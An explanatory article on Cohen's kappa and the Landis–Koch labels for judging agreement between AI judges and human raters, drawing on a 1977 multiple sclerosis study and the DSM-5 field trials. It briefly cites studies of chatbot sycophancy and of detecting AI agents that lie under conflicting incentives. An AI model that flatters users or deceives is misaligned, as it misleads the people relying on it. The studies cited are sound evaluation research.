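# Interpreting agreement between AI judges and human raters with the Landis and Koch labels

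## How an AI judge is compared with human raters

An AI judge is a language model that grades or labels the outputs of AI systems in place of a human rater. Before relying on one, researchers usually give it items that people have also labelled, count how often the labels match, and calculate a statistic from the counts. A common choice is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. Many researchers describe its value with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". These words come from a table that the biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, in a paper whose example data came from the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis.

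The main arguments for AI judges are cost and volume. Chatbots and clinical assistants produce free text, and older automatic metrics only measure how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. Experts can tell whether an answer is complete or safe, but they are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used an AI judge. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

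In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) investigated sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user when it should not. One of their questions was whether people who compare chatbot answers prefer the more agreeable one. To answer it, they had an AI judge grade 41,783 exchanges, and three of the authors labelled 299 items by hand for the main check on that judge.

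### From a sample to a reference label

To validate an AI judge, researchers compare its labels with those of human raters on the same items, called the validation sample. They often control the mix of items instead of drawing the sample purely at random. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of whether language models back up clinical claims with real quotations, used 70 claim-quote pairs. The judge had labeled 30 fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither, which ensured that the human raters saw some of each.

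The sample must also be separate from the material used to build the judge. A judge follows a written prompt that sets out the grading rules, often with a few solved examples, and it tends to do well on items that shaped the prompt. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), in which the judge decides whether an AI agent has lied, splits 60 items in half. It uses one half for development, and annotators labelled the other half only after the grading prompt was final.

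People then label the sample without seeing the judge's answers. In the Meta study, each of the three authors answered one yes-or-no question, whether the response contained inappropriate agreement. They first worked alone, then discussed the cases where they disagreed and settled their final labels. If they still disagreed, each kept their own view.

When several people label each item, their labels have to be reduced to one reference label for comparison with the judge's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the majority label from three annotators. One annotator answered "cannot decide" on two items, but the other two both answered yes, so all 299 items had a majority label. The usual alternative is adjudication, where the people involved work through each disagreement until they settle on one label. The Meta team did this in a second, smaller check. Five annotators labelled 99 items that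 were not examples in the judge's prompt, then worked with the authors to go over the items on which the annotators disagreed. The judge matched the resulting yes-or-no label on 92 of the 99.

### The confusion matrix and the basic statistics

Once each item has a reference label, researchers can draw up a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each label from one rater was paired with each label from the other. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example with 100 items and two possible labels, "yes" and "no". The human labels are 50 "yes" and 50 "no".

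| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Observed agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Some of it would arise even if the judge paid no attention to the items. Imagine a judge that says yes to 60% of them at random, next to a human who says yes to half. The two would coincide on "yes" for 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of the items and on "no" for 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, which makes a chance agreement of 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by the largest possible value of that difference:

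κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agree only as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Precision, recall and F1 are standard measures for classifiers, whose outputs are compared with labels taken as correct. Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" labels that are also "yes" in the human reference, and recall is the share of the reference's "yes" labels that the judge also gives. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of items both sides labelled "yes" divided by the total number of "yes" labels from both sides. The 30 items that both sides labelled "no" do not affect the F1 for "yes".

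Every class has its own F1, so a single overall figure requires some kind of average. Macro F1 counts every class equally. Weighted F1 weights each class by how often the reference rater used it. Micro F1 adds up the joint positives and each rater's positives over all the classes, then computes one F1 from the totals.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | (40 + 30) / 100 | 0.700 |
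| Cohen's kappa | (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) | 0.400 |
| Precision for "yes" | 40 / 60 | 0.667 |
| Recall for "yes" | 40 / 50 | 0.800 |
| F1 for "yes" | (2 × 40) / (60 + 50) | 0.727 |
| F1 for "no" | (2 × 30) / (40 + 50) | 0.667 |
| Macro F1 | (0.727 + 0.667) / 2 | 0.697 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.50 × 0.727 + 0.50 × 0.667 | 0.697 |
| Micro F1 | 2 × (40 + 30) / (100 + 100) | 0.700 |

The same 100 judgments therefore yield figures between 0.40 and 0.80, depending on the statistic. Macro and weighted F1 are equal here only because the human used both labels equally often. When one label is more common, weighted F1 moves towards that label's F1 score. Micro F1 equals observed agreement whenever each rater gives each item exactly one label.

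"Micro" and "macro" have a second meaning when a judge grades each answer against a list of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion that 80% of answers meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that only 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions into one table (micro) gives a kappa near 0.85, while averaging the two kappas (macro) gives 0.55.

Papers sometimes also report correlation coefficients. These add little for yes-or-no labels, because Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation are all the same quantity. In the example, the correlation is 0.408. Kappa is slightly lower, at 0.400, because the judge labels 60 items yes and the human labels 50. If the two rates matched, kappa would equal the correlation.

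### Partial credit on an ordered scale

Many judges use more than two labels, and the labels often have an order. Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally, while weighted kappa penalizes them more the further apart the two labels are. In its quadratic form, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a disagreement of one step has a penalty of 1 and one of two steps has a penalty of 4. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected by chance. With only two labels, every disagreement has the same penalty, so weighted kappa equals plain kappa (0.400 in the example above).

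The 70 items in *Verifiable by Construction* show the difference on three ordered labels: fully supported, partially supported, and neither.

| Pair of raters | One step apart | Two steps apart | Observed agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and judge | 6 | 0 | 91.4% | 0.858 | 0.911 |
| Annotator 2 and judge | 7 | 1 | 88.6% | 0.810 | 0.834 |
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 5 | 1 | 91.4% | 0.853 | 0.858 |

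Annotator 1 disagreed with the judge and with the other annotator on six items each, and the plain kappas are nearly identical. The weighted kappas differ clearly, at 0.911 with the judge and 0.858 with the other annotator. All six disagreements with the judge were between adjacent ratings, for a total penalty of 6, compared with about 67 expected by chance. The two annotators rated one item at opposite ends of the scale, which raised their total penalty to 9, compared with about 63 expected by chance. That item accounts for most of the gap between the weighted kappas.

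### Reliability, validity and the choice of comparison

A labelling scheme is reliable if an item would get the same label again, whether from the same raters or new ones. It is valid if the label captures what the researcher meant to measure. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement metrics, that high agreement can arise from oversimplified or biased guidelines, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the items. For example, if the instructions for detecting flattery told raters to mark every reply that contains a compliment, raters would rarely disagree, but they would mislabel well-deserved praise as flattery.

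Agreement statistics measure reliability. Whether a match between judge and human is also good evidence of validity depends on how good the human label is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their majority label as a practical reference, not infallible truth. They also caution that the kappas among their three human raters, which run from 0.814 to 0.939, are based on labels finalised after discussion, so they do not show how well people agree when they work independently.

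A comparison can treat the judge and the human as equals or treat the human as the reference. Kappa suits the first approach because it stays the same if the two raters swap places. Precision and recall suit the second, and a swap turns one into the other. The Meta study reports both kinds of measure. Its judge and the human majority both answered yes on 131 items and both answered no on 144. On the other 24, the judge answered yes and the majority answered no. Observed agreement is 92.0%, kappa is 0.840 and F1 is 91.6%. All three figures would be the same if those 24 disagreements ran the other way. The recall of 100% and the precision of 84.5% show the direction, because the judge answered yes on every item where the majority did and also on some where the majority answered no.

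The measured agreement also depends on which human the judge is compared with. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, compares its judge with each of two reviewers separately and finds kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. The two reviewers have a kappa of 0.82 with each other, and this human–human agreement serves as a baseline for the judge.

An AI judge generally agrees more with the majority vote of several raters than with a single rater, probably because the vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model judged whether the captions that a search system returned for an image were correct. Its kappa was 0.65 against the majority of three annotators but only 0.57 to 0.61 against each annotator individually, slightly below the 0.64 to 0.68 between annotators. The choice of human comparison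 can change the result much more than this. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

### The Landis–Koch labels

Kappa has no unit, and few readers know offhand whether 0.71 is high. Some researchers therefore set a threshold in advance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* accepts a judge only if, on both the development and held-out items, its kappa reaches 0.70 and the human consensus rejects no more than 15% of its "lie" labels. More often, researchers describe the value in words, generally using the Landis–Koch labels, the six terms that the 1977 paper assigned to ranges of kappa.

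| Label | Highest kappa | Lowest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Substantial | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Fair | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Slight | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The sixth label, "poor", covers all negative values.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots. The paper compares its AI judge with six human annotators on 90 chatbot responses and reports a pooled kappa of 0.71, which it describes as "substantial agreement under the Landis–Koch convention". The same judge produced the roughly 91,000 verdicts used to calculate the benchmark's published violation rates and to check them.

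## The 1977 multiple sclerosis study that introduced the labels

In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) set out to give researchers a general way to test how well observers agree when they sort people or things into categories. Statisticians already had standard methods for numerical measurements, based on the analysis of variance, but for categories they had many separate measures and tests, including Cohen's kappa. Landis and Koch wrote these measures as functions of the proportions in a confusion matrix and estimated the sampling error of several at once. They could then test, for example, whether two observers agree more than expected by chance, or whether they agree equally well on two groups of patients.

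Landis and Koch illustrated their method with a set of multiple sclerosis diagnoses, and they introduced the six labels only to describe the results of that example.

### Two neurologists and 218 patients

The diagnoses came from a study that Westlund and Kurland published in 1953. They wanted to compare the geographical distribution of the disease, so one neurologist examined patients in Winnipeg and another examined patients in New Orleans. Afterwards each neurologist reviewed his own patients' records without seeing his earlier diagnosis and put every patient into one of four classes: certain, probable, possible (odds of 50:50), and doubtful, which also covered "unlikely" and "definitely not". Each then did the same with the other city's records, so both men classified all 149 Winnipeg patients and all 69 New Orleans patients. These are the results for Winnipeg:

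| | Winnipeg neurologist: certain | Probable | Possible | Doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans neurologist: certain | 38 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Probable | 33 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| Possible | 10 | 14 | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| Doubtful | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Total | 84 | 37 | 11 | 17 | 149 |

The neurologists gave the same diagnosis to the 64 Winnipeg patients on the diagonal, an observed agreement of 43%. The chance agreement calculated from the Winnipeg totals is 28%, so kappa for that group is (0.430 − 0.280) / (1 − 0.280) = 0.208. In the New Orleans group, the neurologists agreed on 33 of 69 patients, or 48%.

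Much of the disagreement was in the same direction. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the Winnipeg patients certain cases, while his colleague called only 44 of them certain. Landis and Koch tested the totals separately from the patient-by-patient matches and found that the two men used the four classes at significantly different rates. Unequal totals also limit how high kappa can be. If the neurologists had agreed on 109 patients, the most their totals allow, kappa would still have been only 0.63.

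This was a serious problem for Westlund and Kurland's question, because the estimated difference between the two cities depended heavily on which neurologist made the diagnoses. The New Orleans neurologist classified 30% of the Winnipeg patients and 12% of the New Orleans patients as certain cases, a gap of 18 percentage points. The Winnipeg neurologist classified 56% and 16% as certain, a gap of 40 points.

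### Four definitions of agreement

To find out which boundaries between the classes caused the disagreement, Landis and Koch calculated kappa four times on the same diagnoses, each time accepting more kinds of mismatch as agreement. They first counted only exact matches. Next they treated "certain" and "probable" as the same diagnosis, and then did the same for "possible" and "doubtful", which left two broad classes. The fourth calculation accepted any two neighbouring classes, so "probable" also matched "possible" and only diagnoses two or more steps apart counted as disagreement.

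| What counts as agreement | Winnipeg: observed agreement | Kappa | Label | New Orleans: observed agreement | Kappa | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 43.0% | 0.208 | Fair | 47.8% | 0.297 | Fair |
| Certain and probable merged | 68.5% | 0.328 | Fair | 56.5% | 0.332 | Fair |
| Possible and doubtful merged too | 74.5% | 0.408 | Moderate | 68.1% | 0.386 | Fair |
| Any neighbouring classes | 85.9% | 0.596 | Moderate | 92.8% | 0.789 | Substantial |

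The labels in the table depend on rounding kappa to two decimals, because Landis and Koch gave their ranges to two decimals. The unrounded values 0.208 and 0.408 fall in the gaps between ranges, the first between 0.20 and 0.21 and the second between 0.40 and 0.41.

The two neurologists' diagnoses are the same in the top and bottom rows, but the Winnipeg label rises from "fair" to "moderate" and the New Orleans label from "fair" to "substantial".

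In the Winnipeg group, every increase from one of the four kappas to the next was statistically significant, which suggests that the neurologists drew all three boundaries differently. In the New Orleans group, only the last increase was significant, because the Winnipeg neurologist rated "probable" 13 patients whom his colleague rated "possible". Landis and Koch cautioned that the New Orleans sample was small and that the underlying pattern may have been the same in both groups.

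### Why merging categories changes kappa

Merging two classes can only raise observed agreement, but it also raises chance agreement, so kappa can rise or fall. In *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, Warrens (2010) adapts an earlier result by Schouten to give the condition for each outcome. Merging raises kappa if the number of disagreements between the two classes, divided by the number expected by chance, is larger than the same ratio for all disagreements in the table, and lowers kappa if it is smaller.

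In Winnipeg the neurologists disagreed on 85 patients, compared with about 107 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.79. They split between "certain" and "probable" on 38 patients, compared with about 37 expected, a ratio of 1.02. Because this ratio is higher than the overall 0.79, merging the two classes raises kappa, from 0.208 to 0.328. They split between "certain" and "doubtful" on only 4 patients, compared with 18 expected. Merging those two classes would make no medical sense, and it would lower kappa to 0.09 even though observed agreement would rise from 43% to 46%.

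Warrens proves that in any nontrivial table with three or more categories, merging some pair of categories raises kappa and merging some other pair lowers it. One of his examples is a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, with five categories and a kappa of 0.182, which is "slight" on the Landis–Koch scale. Successive mergers can raise kappa to 0.406, which is "moderate" after rounding, or lower it to −0.282, which is "poor".

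Merging neighbouring categories usually raises kappa when the categories are ordered, because raters mostly disagree by one step and merging removes the most common disagreements. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page on kappa, gives the example of 366 patients whose physical health a general practitioner and a health visitor each rated as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13. It rose to 0.19 when "poor" and "fair" were merged, and to 0.31 when "good" and "excellent" were merged too. With unordered answers, merging can lower kappa. When schoolchildren answered a question about coughing twice, merging "no" with "don't know" raised observed agreement from 73% to 78% but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39, which changed the label from "moderate" to "fair".

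Partial credit for near misses has a similar effect. Quadratic weighted kappa on the Winnipeg diagnoses is 0.52, compared with 0.208 for plain kappa. Landis and Koch also tried a partial-credit scheme with different weights, which gave 0.315 for Winnipeg and 0.407 for New Orleans.

Merging categories can still be appropriate, but the reason has to come from how the labels will be used. If doctors would treat certain and probable cases alike, a kappa that ignores the difference is the relevant one. Warrens warns that a merged scale may be more reliable but no longer look like a sensible measure of the thing itself. The University of York page likewise advises choosing the weights for weighted kappa in advance instead of deriving them from the data. The same applies when an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 5 but its developers validate only a pass-or-fail version of the score. The resulting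 kappa does not measure how well the judge separates a 4 from a 5.

### How Landis and Koch justified the ranges

Landis and Koch introduced the labels in a single sentence, to provide "consistent nomenclature" for describing the strength of agreement. Directly below the table they wrote that the divisions "are clearly arbitrary" but provide useful "benchmarks" for discussing "the specific example" of the multiple sclerosis data.

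Landis and Koch gave no other justification for the boundaries, which divide the scale from zero upwards into five equal parts. They did not derive them from earlier studies, estimate the consequences of a wrong diagnosis or offer a statistical argument for placing a boundary at 0.60 instead of 0.55 or 0.70.

Landis and Koch also used the labels sparingly. Near the end of the analysis, they noted that kappa reached a "moderate" to "substantial" level only under the most lenient definition of agreement. They did not use the word "fair" for the exact diagnoses. They concluded instead that the diagnostic criteria were "not very distinct" as these two neurologists applied them, a much less favorable judgment than "fair agreement".

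One minus kappa is the observed disagreement as a share of the disagreement expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, consider this measure more intuitive than kappa itself. With a kappa of 0.208, the two neurologists disagreed about the Winnipeg patients 79% as often as they would have by assigning diagnoses at random in the same proportions.

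### The sampling error of the kappas

All these kappas are estimates from a limited number of patients, and another sample from the same population would have given somewhat different values. Landis and Koch published a covariance matrix, which contains the estimated variance of each kappa from sample to sample and estimates of how the kappas would vary together. The square root of a kappa's variance is its standard error. The kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way would contain the population value in about 95% of repeated samples.

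For exact matches in Winnipeg, the variance is 0.002546 and the standard error is 0.050, so the interval is 0.208 ± 0.099. For New Orleans, the variance is 0.006163, more than twice as large, mainly because the New Orleans group is less than half the size.

| Patients and definition | Kappa | Standard error | 95% interval | Labels within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg, exact match | 0.208 | 0.050 | 0.11 to 0.31 | Slight, fair |
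| New Orleans, exact match | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.14 to 0.45 | Slight, fair, moderate |
| Winnipeg, neighbouring classes | 0.596 | 0.075 | 0.45 to 0.74 | Moderate, substantial |
| New Orleans, neighbouring classes | 0.789 | 0.088 | 0.62 to 0.96 | Substantial, almost perfect |

Every interval covers at least two labels. The exact-match interval for Winnipeg, based on 149 patients, is about 0.20 wide. That is roughly the width of one label's range, so the interval would fit inside a single label only if kappa fell almost exactly in the middle of that range. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many patients. Landis and Koch found that a single kappa of 0.236, with a standard error of 0.042, could describe exact agreement in both cities. Its interval runs from 0.15 to 0.32, which still covers both "slight" and "fair".

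Few papers publish a covariance matrix, but readers can often estimate the interval themselves. The University of York page gives an approximate formula that needs only the observed agreement, the chance agreement and the number of items n:

SE(κ) = √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²)]

This gives a standard error of 0.056 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.32 for exact matches in Winnipeg, which is close to the result from the published variance.

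The statistician Kilem Gwet later proposed a way to build this uncertainty into the choice of label. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?*, a study of stakeholders' opinions, applied his method to the Landis–Koch scale. The researcher starts at the top label and moves down until the probability that the coefficient lies in that range or a higher one is at least 95%. Using a normal approximation, the probability that the two neurologists' kappa for exact matches is above 0.20 is about 56% for Winnipeg and 89% for New Orleans, so under Gwet's method both drop from the usual "fair" to "slight". The two kappas for neighbouring classes keep their labels.

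### From one example to a general scale

Pierson (2014), in *Statisticians Prominent in Top 100 Cited Articles List*, reports that the 1977 paper ranked 68th in the journal *Nature*'s list of the most cited articles of all time. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)*, report that it had more than 92,000 citations on Google Scholar by 2025, but they consider the theoretical basis of the scale scant.

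Other authors who reprinted the table often dropped the caveat that its divisions are arbitrary, and sometimes changed the ranges. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Benchmarks for kappa* omits the caveat. It also labels a kappa of exactly 0.00 "poor" and starts "slight" at 0.01, which leaves negative values without a label. The University of York page slightly adapts the scale, labeling everything below 0.20 "poor" and replacing "substantial" with "good". The kappa of 0.13 it reports for the health ratings is therefore "poor" on the adapted scale but "slight" on the original. The page does warn that the scale is only a guide and that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment.

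Vanbelle and colleagues object that the labels are subjective, that researchers apply them to statistics other than kappa, and that they don't account for confidence intervals. Some recent users address the last objection by reporting the uncertainty next to the label. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026), a software engineering study, had raters classify 104 app reviews and described the kappas with the Landis–Koch labels. It also gives 95% intervals, obtained by recalculating kappa on 5,000 random resamples of the reviews, and states that the cutoffs "are conventions".

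## The DSM-5 field trials and the competing scales

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of psychiatric diagnoses. Before the fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013, field trials tested how well two clinicians agreed when they independently diagnosed the same patient. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most of the diagnoses had "good to very good reliability". On the scale used for the trials, "good" began at a kappa of 0.40, which Landis and Koch label "fair".

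### Five alternatives to the Landis–Koch labels

The DSM-5 scale is one of several alternatives to the Landis and Koch labels. The statistician Joseph Fleiss gave a three-part scale for kappa in a 1981 textbook, and the medical statistician Douglas Altman gave a five-part one in 1991. Mary McHugh proposed stricter wording for health researchers in 2012. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff set two thresholds for his coefficient, alpha.

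| Scale | Statistic | Ranges and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss | Kappa | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.75 fair to good; above 0.75 excellent |
| Altman | Kappa | Poor up to 0.20; fair from 0.21; moderate from 0.41; good from 0.61; very good from 0.81 |
| McHugh | Kappa | 0.00–0.20 none; 0.21–0.39 minimal; 0.40–0.59 weak; 0.60–0.79 moderate; 0.80–0.90 strong; above 0.90 almost perfect |
| DSM-5 field trials | Intraclass kappa | Unacceptable below 0.20; questionable from 0.20; good from 0.40; very good from 0.60; excellent from 0.80 |
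| Krippendorff | Alpha | Below 0.667 discard the data; 0.667–0.799 tentative conclusions only; 0.800 and above reliable |

The scales use some of the same words for different ranges. A "moderate" kappa is between 0.41 and 0.60 for both Altman and Landis and Koch, but between 0.60 and 0.79 for McHugh. A kappa of 0.50 is "weak" on McHugh's scale and "good" on the DSM-5 scale.

Most of these authors said little about why they chose their boundaries. Fleiss offered his as suitable for most purposes. Altman slightly adapted the 1977 table. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, prefers Altman's version because a negative kappa suggests active disagreement to him, and because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true. Neither reason explains the numerical boundaries. McHugh thought the usual labels too lenient for health research, where faulty data can lead to bad changes in treatment.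 Krippendorff and the DSM-5 organisers gave fuller arguments.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort newspaper articles, broadcasts and other material into categories. It compares two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected between labels paired at random from the pool of all raters' labels. Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's label rates separate when it estimates chance agreement, while alpha treats the raters as interchangeable.

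In the earlier example of 100 items, the judge answered "yes" 60 times and the human 50 times, which gives 110 "yes" labels and 90 "no" labels in total. Two labels drawn at random from these 200 differ with probability 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199) = 0.497. The raters actually disagreed on 30% of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.300/0.497 = 0.397. Kappa for the same table is 0.400. The difference between the two coefficients grows when the raters use the labels at very different rates. Alpha's main advantage, though, is that it works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ordered or numerical scales, where it can count a large gap between two ratings as a larger disagreement.

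Krippendorff held that the minimum acceptable alpha should depend on how harmful a wrong conclusion would be. The thresholds of 0.667 and 0.800 are conventions for researchers who do not know this. They are more useful than a label such as "substantial" in one respect, because researchers can use them to decide what to do with the data. But Krippendorff's argument gives no reason to choose 0.667 over 0.65 or 0.70.

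Computational linguists took up these thresholds in the 1990s, while building hand-labelled collections of text and dialogue. Jean Carletta argued in 1996 that the field should replace its assortment of agreement measures with kappa, and she offered Krippendorff's cut-offs from content analysis as a guide to interpreting it. In a 2008 survey, Ron Artstein and Massimo Poesio reported that in their own annotation work only values above 0.8 had ensured reasonable quality. They recommended 0.8 for projects that needed a threshold, but doubted that one threshold could suit every purpose.

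### How the field trials tested a diagnosis

The DSM-5 trials took place at seven adult and four child psychiatry sites. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes a stratified sample, in which the researchers sorted patients into groups and controlled how many came from each so that clinics would supply enough patients with rare disorders. At the Houston site, 47% of the clinic's patients qualified for the post-traumatic stress disorder group, but that group made up only 18% of the sample. The researchers then weighted the results to match the clinic's usual mix. The weighting matters because, as Bland explains, a sample with extra patients from rare categories gives a higher kappa than the clinic's whole population would.

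Two clinicians interviewed each patient, between four hours and two weeks apart. A computer assigned the clinicians at random, and neither knew of any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed as they normally would, then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms.

The DSM-5 field trials used a test–retest design, in which two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately. This design usually produces lower kappas than having two clinicians watch the same recorded interview, because patients may describe their symptoms differently the second time. An AI judge and a human rater normally read the same text, so their disagreements don't come from changes in the material. A kappa of 0.60 between two separate interviews is therefore harder to achieve than a kappa of 0.60 between two readings of one transcript.

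Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, reported the results as intraclass kappas, which estimate chance agreement from the two clinicians' combined rate of diagnosis. With two raters, intraclass kappa equals Krippendorff's alpha apart from a small correction for sample size, so Krippendorff's thresholds fit it at least as well as the Landis–Koch labels do.

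| Adult diagnosis | Kappa (95% interval) | DSM-5 | Landis–Koch | Altman | Fleiss | McHugh | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 0.28 (0.20–0.35) | Questionable | Fair | Fair | Poor | Minimal | Discard |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.20 (0.02–0.36) | Questionable | Slight | Poor | Poor | None | Discard |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34–0.59) | Good | Moderate | Moderate | Fair to good | Weak | Discard |
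| PTSD | 0.67 (0.59–0.75) | Very good | Substantial | Good | Fair to good | Moderate | Tentative |

The trials produced usable kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children. On the DSM-5 scale, five were "very good", nine "good", six "questionable" and three "unacceptable", so Kupfer's phrase covered the 14 rated "good" or "very good". On Altman's scale, only five of the 23 reach "good" and none reaches "very good", while on Fleiss's scale nine of the 23 are "poor".

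Some of the "good" results also came from averaging sites with very different kappas. Bipolar I disorder had a kappa of 0.73 ("very good") at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 ("questionable") in San Antonio, which combined to 0.56 ("good"). Kappas for borderline personality disorder and mild neurocognitive disorder differed similarly between sites. In all three cases the sites' 95% intervals did not overlap, and Regier and colleagues warned readers to treat the combined kappas with caution.

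### What the kappas mean for a patient

Helena Chmura Kraemer, a statistician who worked on the trials, and her colleagues had a more concrete way to read the figures, using the intraclass kappa to find the chance that a second clinician will repeat a diagnosis. If a share P of the clinic's patients have the diagnosis, the chance that the second clinician makes it is κ + P(1 − κ) for patients who received it from the first clinician and P(1 − κ) for the others. Kappa is the difference between these two chances.

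For depression in Houston, kappa was 0.25 and the prevalence was 36%. At those values, a second clinician would diagnose depression in 52% of the patients the first had diagnosed with it and in 27% of those the first had not. For PTSD at the same site, with a kappa of 0.69 and a prevalence of 42%, the figures are 82% and 13%. These percentages show the problem with the depression result more clearly than "questionable", "fair" or "poor", because a patient can see from them how likely a second opinion is to change the diagnosis.

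The low result for depression was awkward because its criteria had not changed from the previous edition. Regier and colleagues attributed much of it to patients who had several disorders at once. One clinician might record depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD separately, while another decided that PTSD explained all the symptoms. The two would then agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three diagnoses. Earlier trials had often excluded such patients. The explanation is plausible, but clinicians see these patients every day, so it does not make the diagnosis more reliable in practice.

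### The dispute over what to expect

Kraemer and her colleagues had set out their expectations in January 2012, in "DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?". The trial results were still being analysed then, according to Psychiatric News. Kraemer's group argued that psychiatry should not hold itself to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. They wrote that when two doctors look at the same X-ray or interview, kappas most often fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The few test–retest studies they found had kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

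They concluded from these figures that a kappa above 0.8 for a psychiatric diagnosis would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected to the last of these. Robert Spitzer had led the work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition that introduced explicit diagnostic criteria. He and his co-authors pointed out that psychiatric researchers had long followed Fleiss in calling kappas below 0.4 poor. They also disputed the medical comparison. The researchers who measured 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections had called that reliability poor, so their study was not evidence that medicine accepted such values. DSM-III had also done better, with an overall test–retest kappa of 0.66 for its main group of disorders. A response in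 Psychiatric Times called the new standard "a drastic lowering of the bar".

Kraemer's group replied that the DSM-III figure was probably too high. Clinicians in that trial had chosen which patients to include, and nobody had checked that the two diagnoses were independent. Only three diagnoses had 25 or more cases. Four kappas were 1.00, but each came from three or fewer cases. The group also narrowed its claim, saying that kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a little random error can hide a weak signal.

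These are good reasons to distrust a direct comparison with DSM-III, but rarity does not explain the two most embarrassing results, because neither disorder was rare at the sites that tested it. The prevalence of depression was 19% to 37% at its four adult sites, and that of generalized anxiety was 20% at its one site.

A computer-assisted interview can produce higher values. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports kappas of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety among 60 people interviewed twice. These results do not refute Kraemer's group, who wanted to know how clinicians perform with their usual methods, but they do suggest that part of the disagreement in the DSM-5 trials came from how clinicians conducted the interviews rather than from the disorders themselves.

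Much of the dispute comes from two different meanings of "acceptable". Kraemer's group asked what level of agreement clinicians can usually achieve, and Spitzer's group asked what level research and treatment need. Evidence that other doctors often disagree too is relevant to the first question but cannot settle the second, because a kappa may be typical of medicine and still too low for the decision that depends on it.

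### Two AI papers with a result of 0.71

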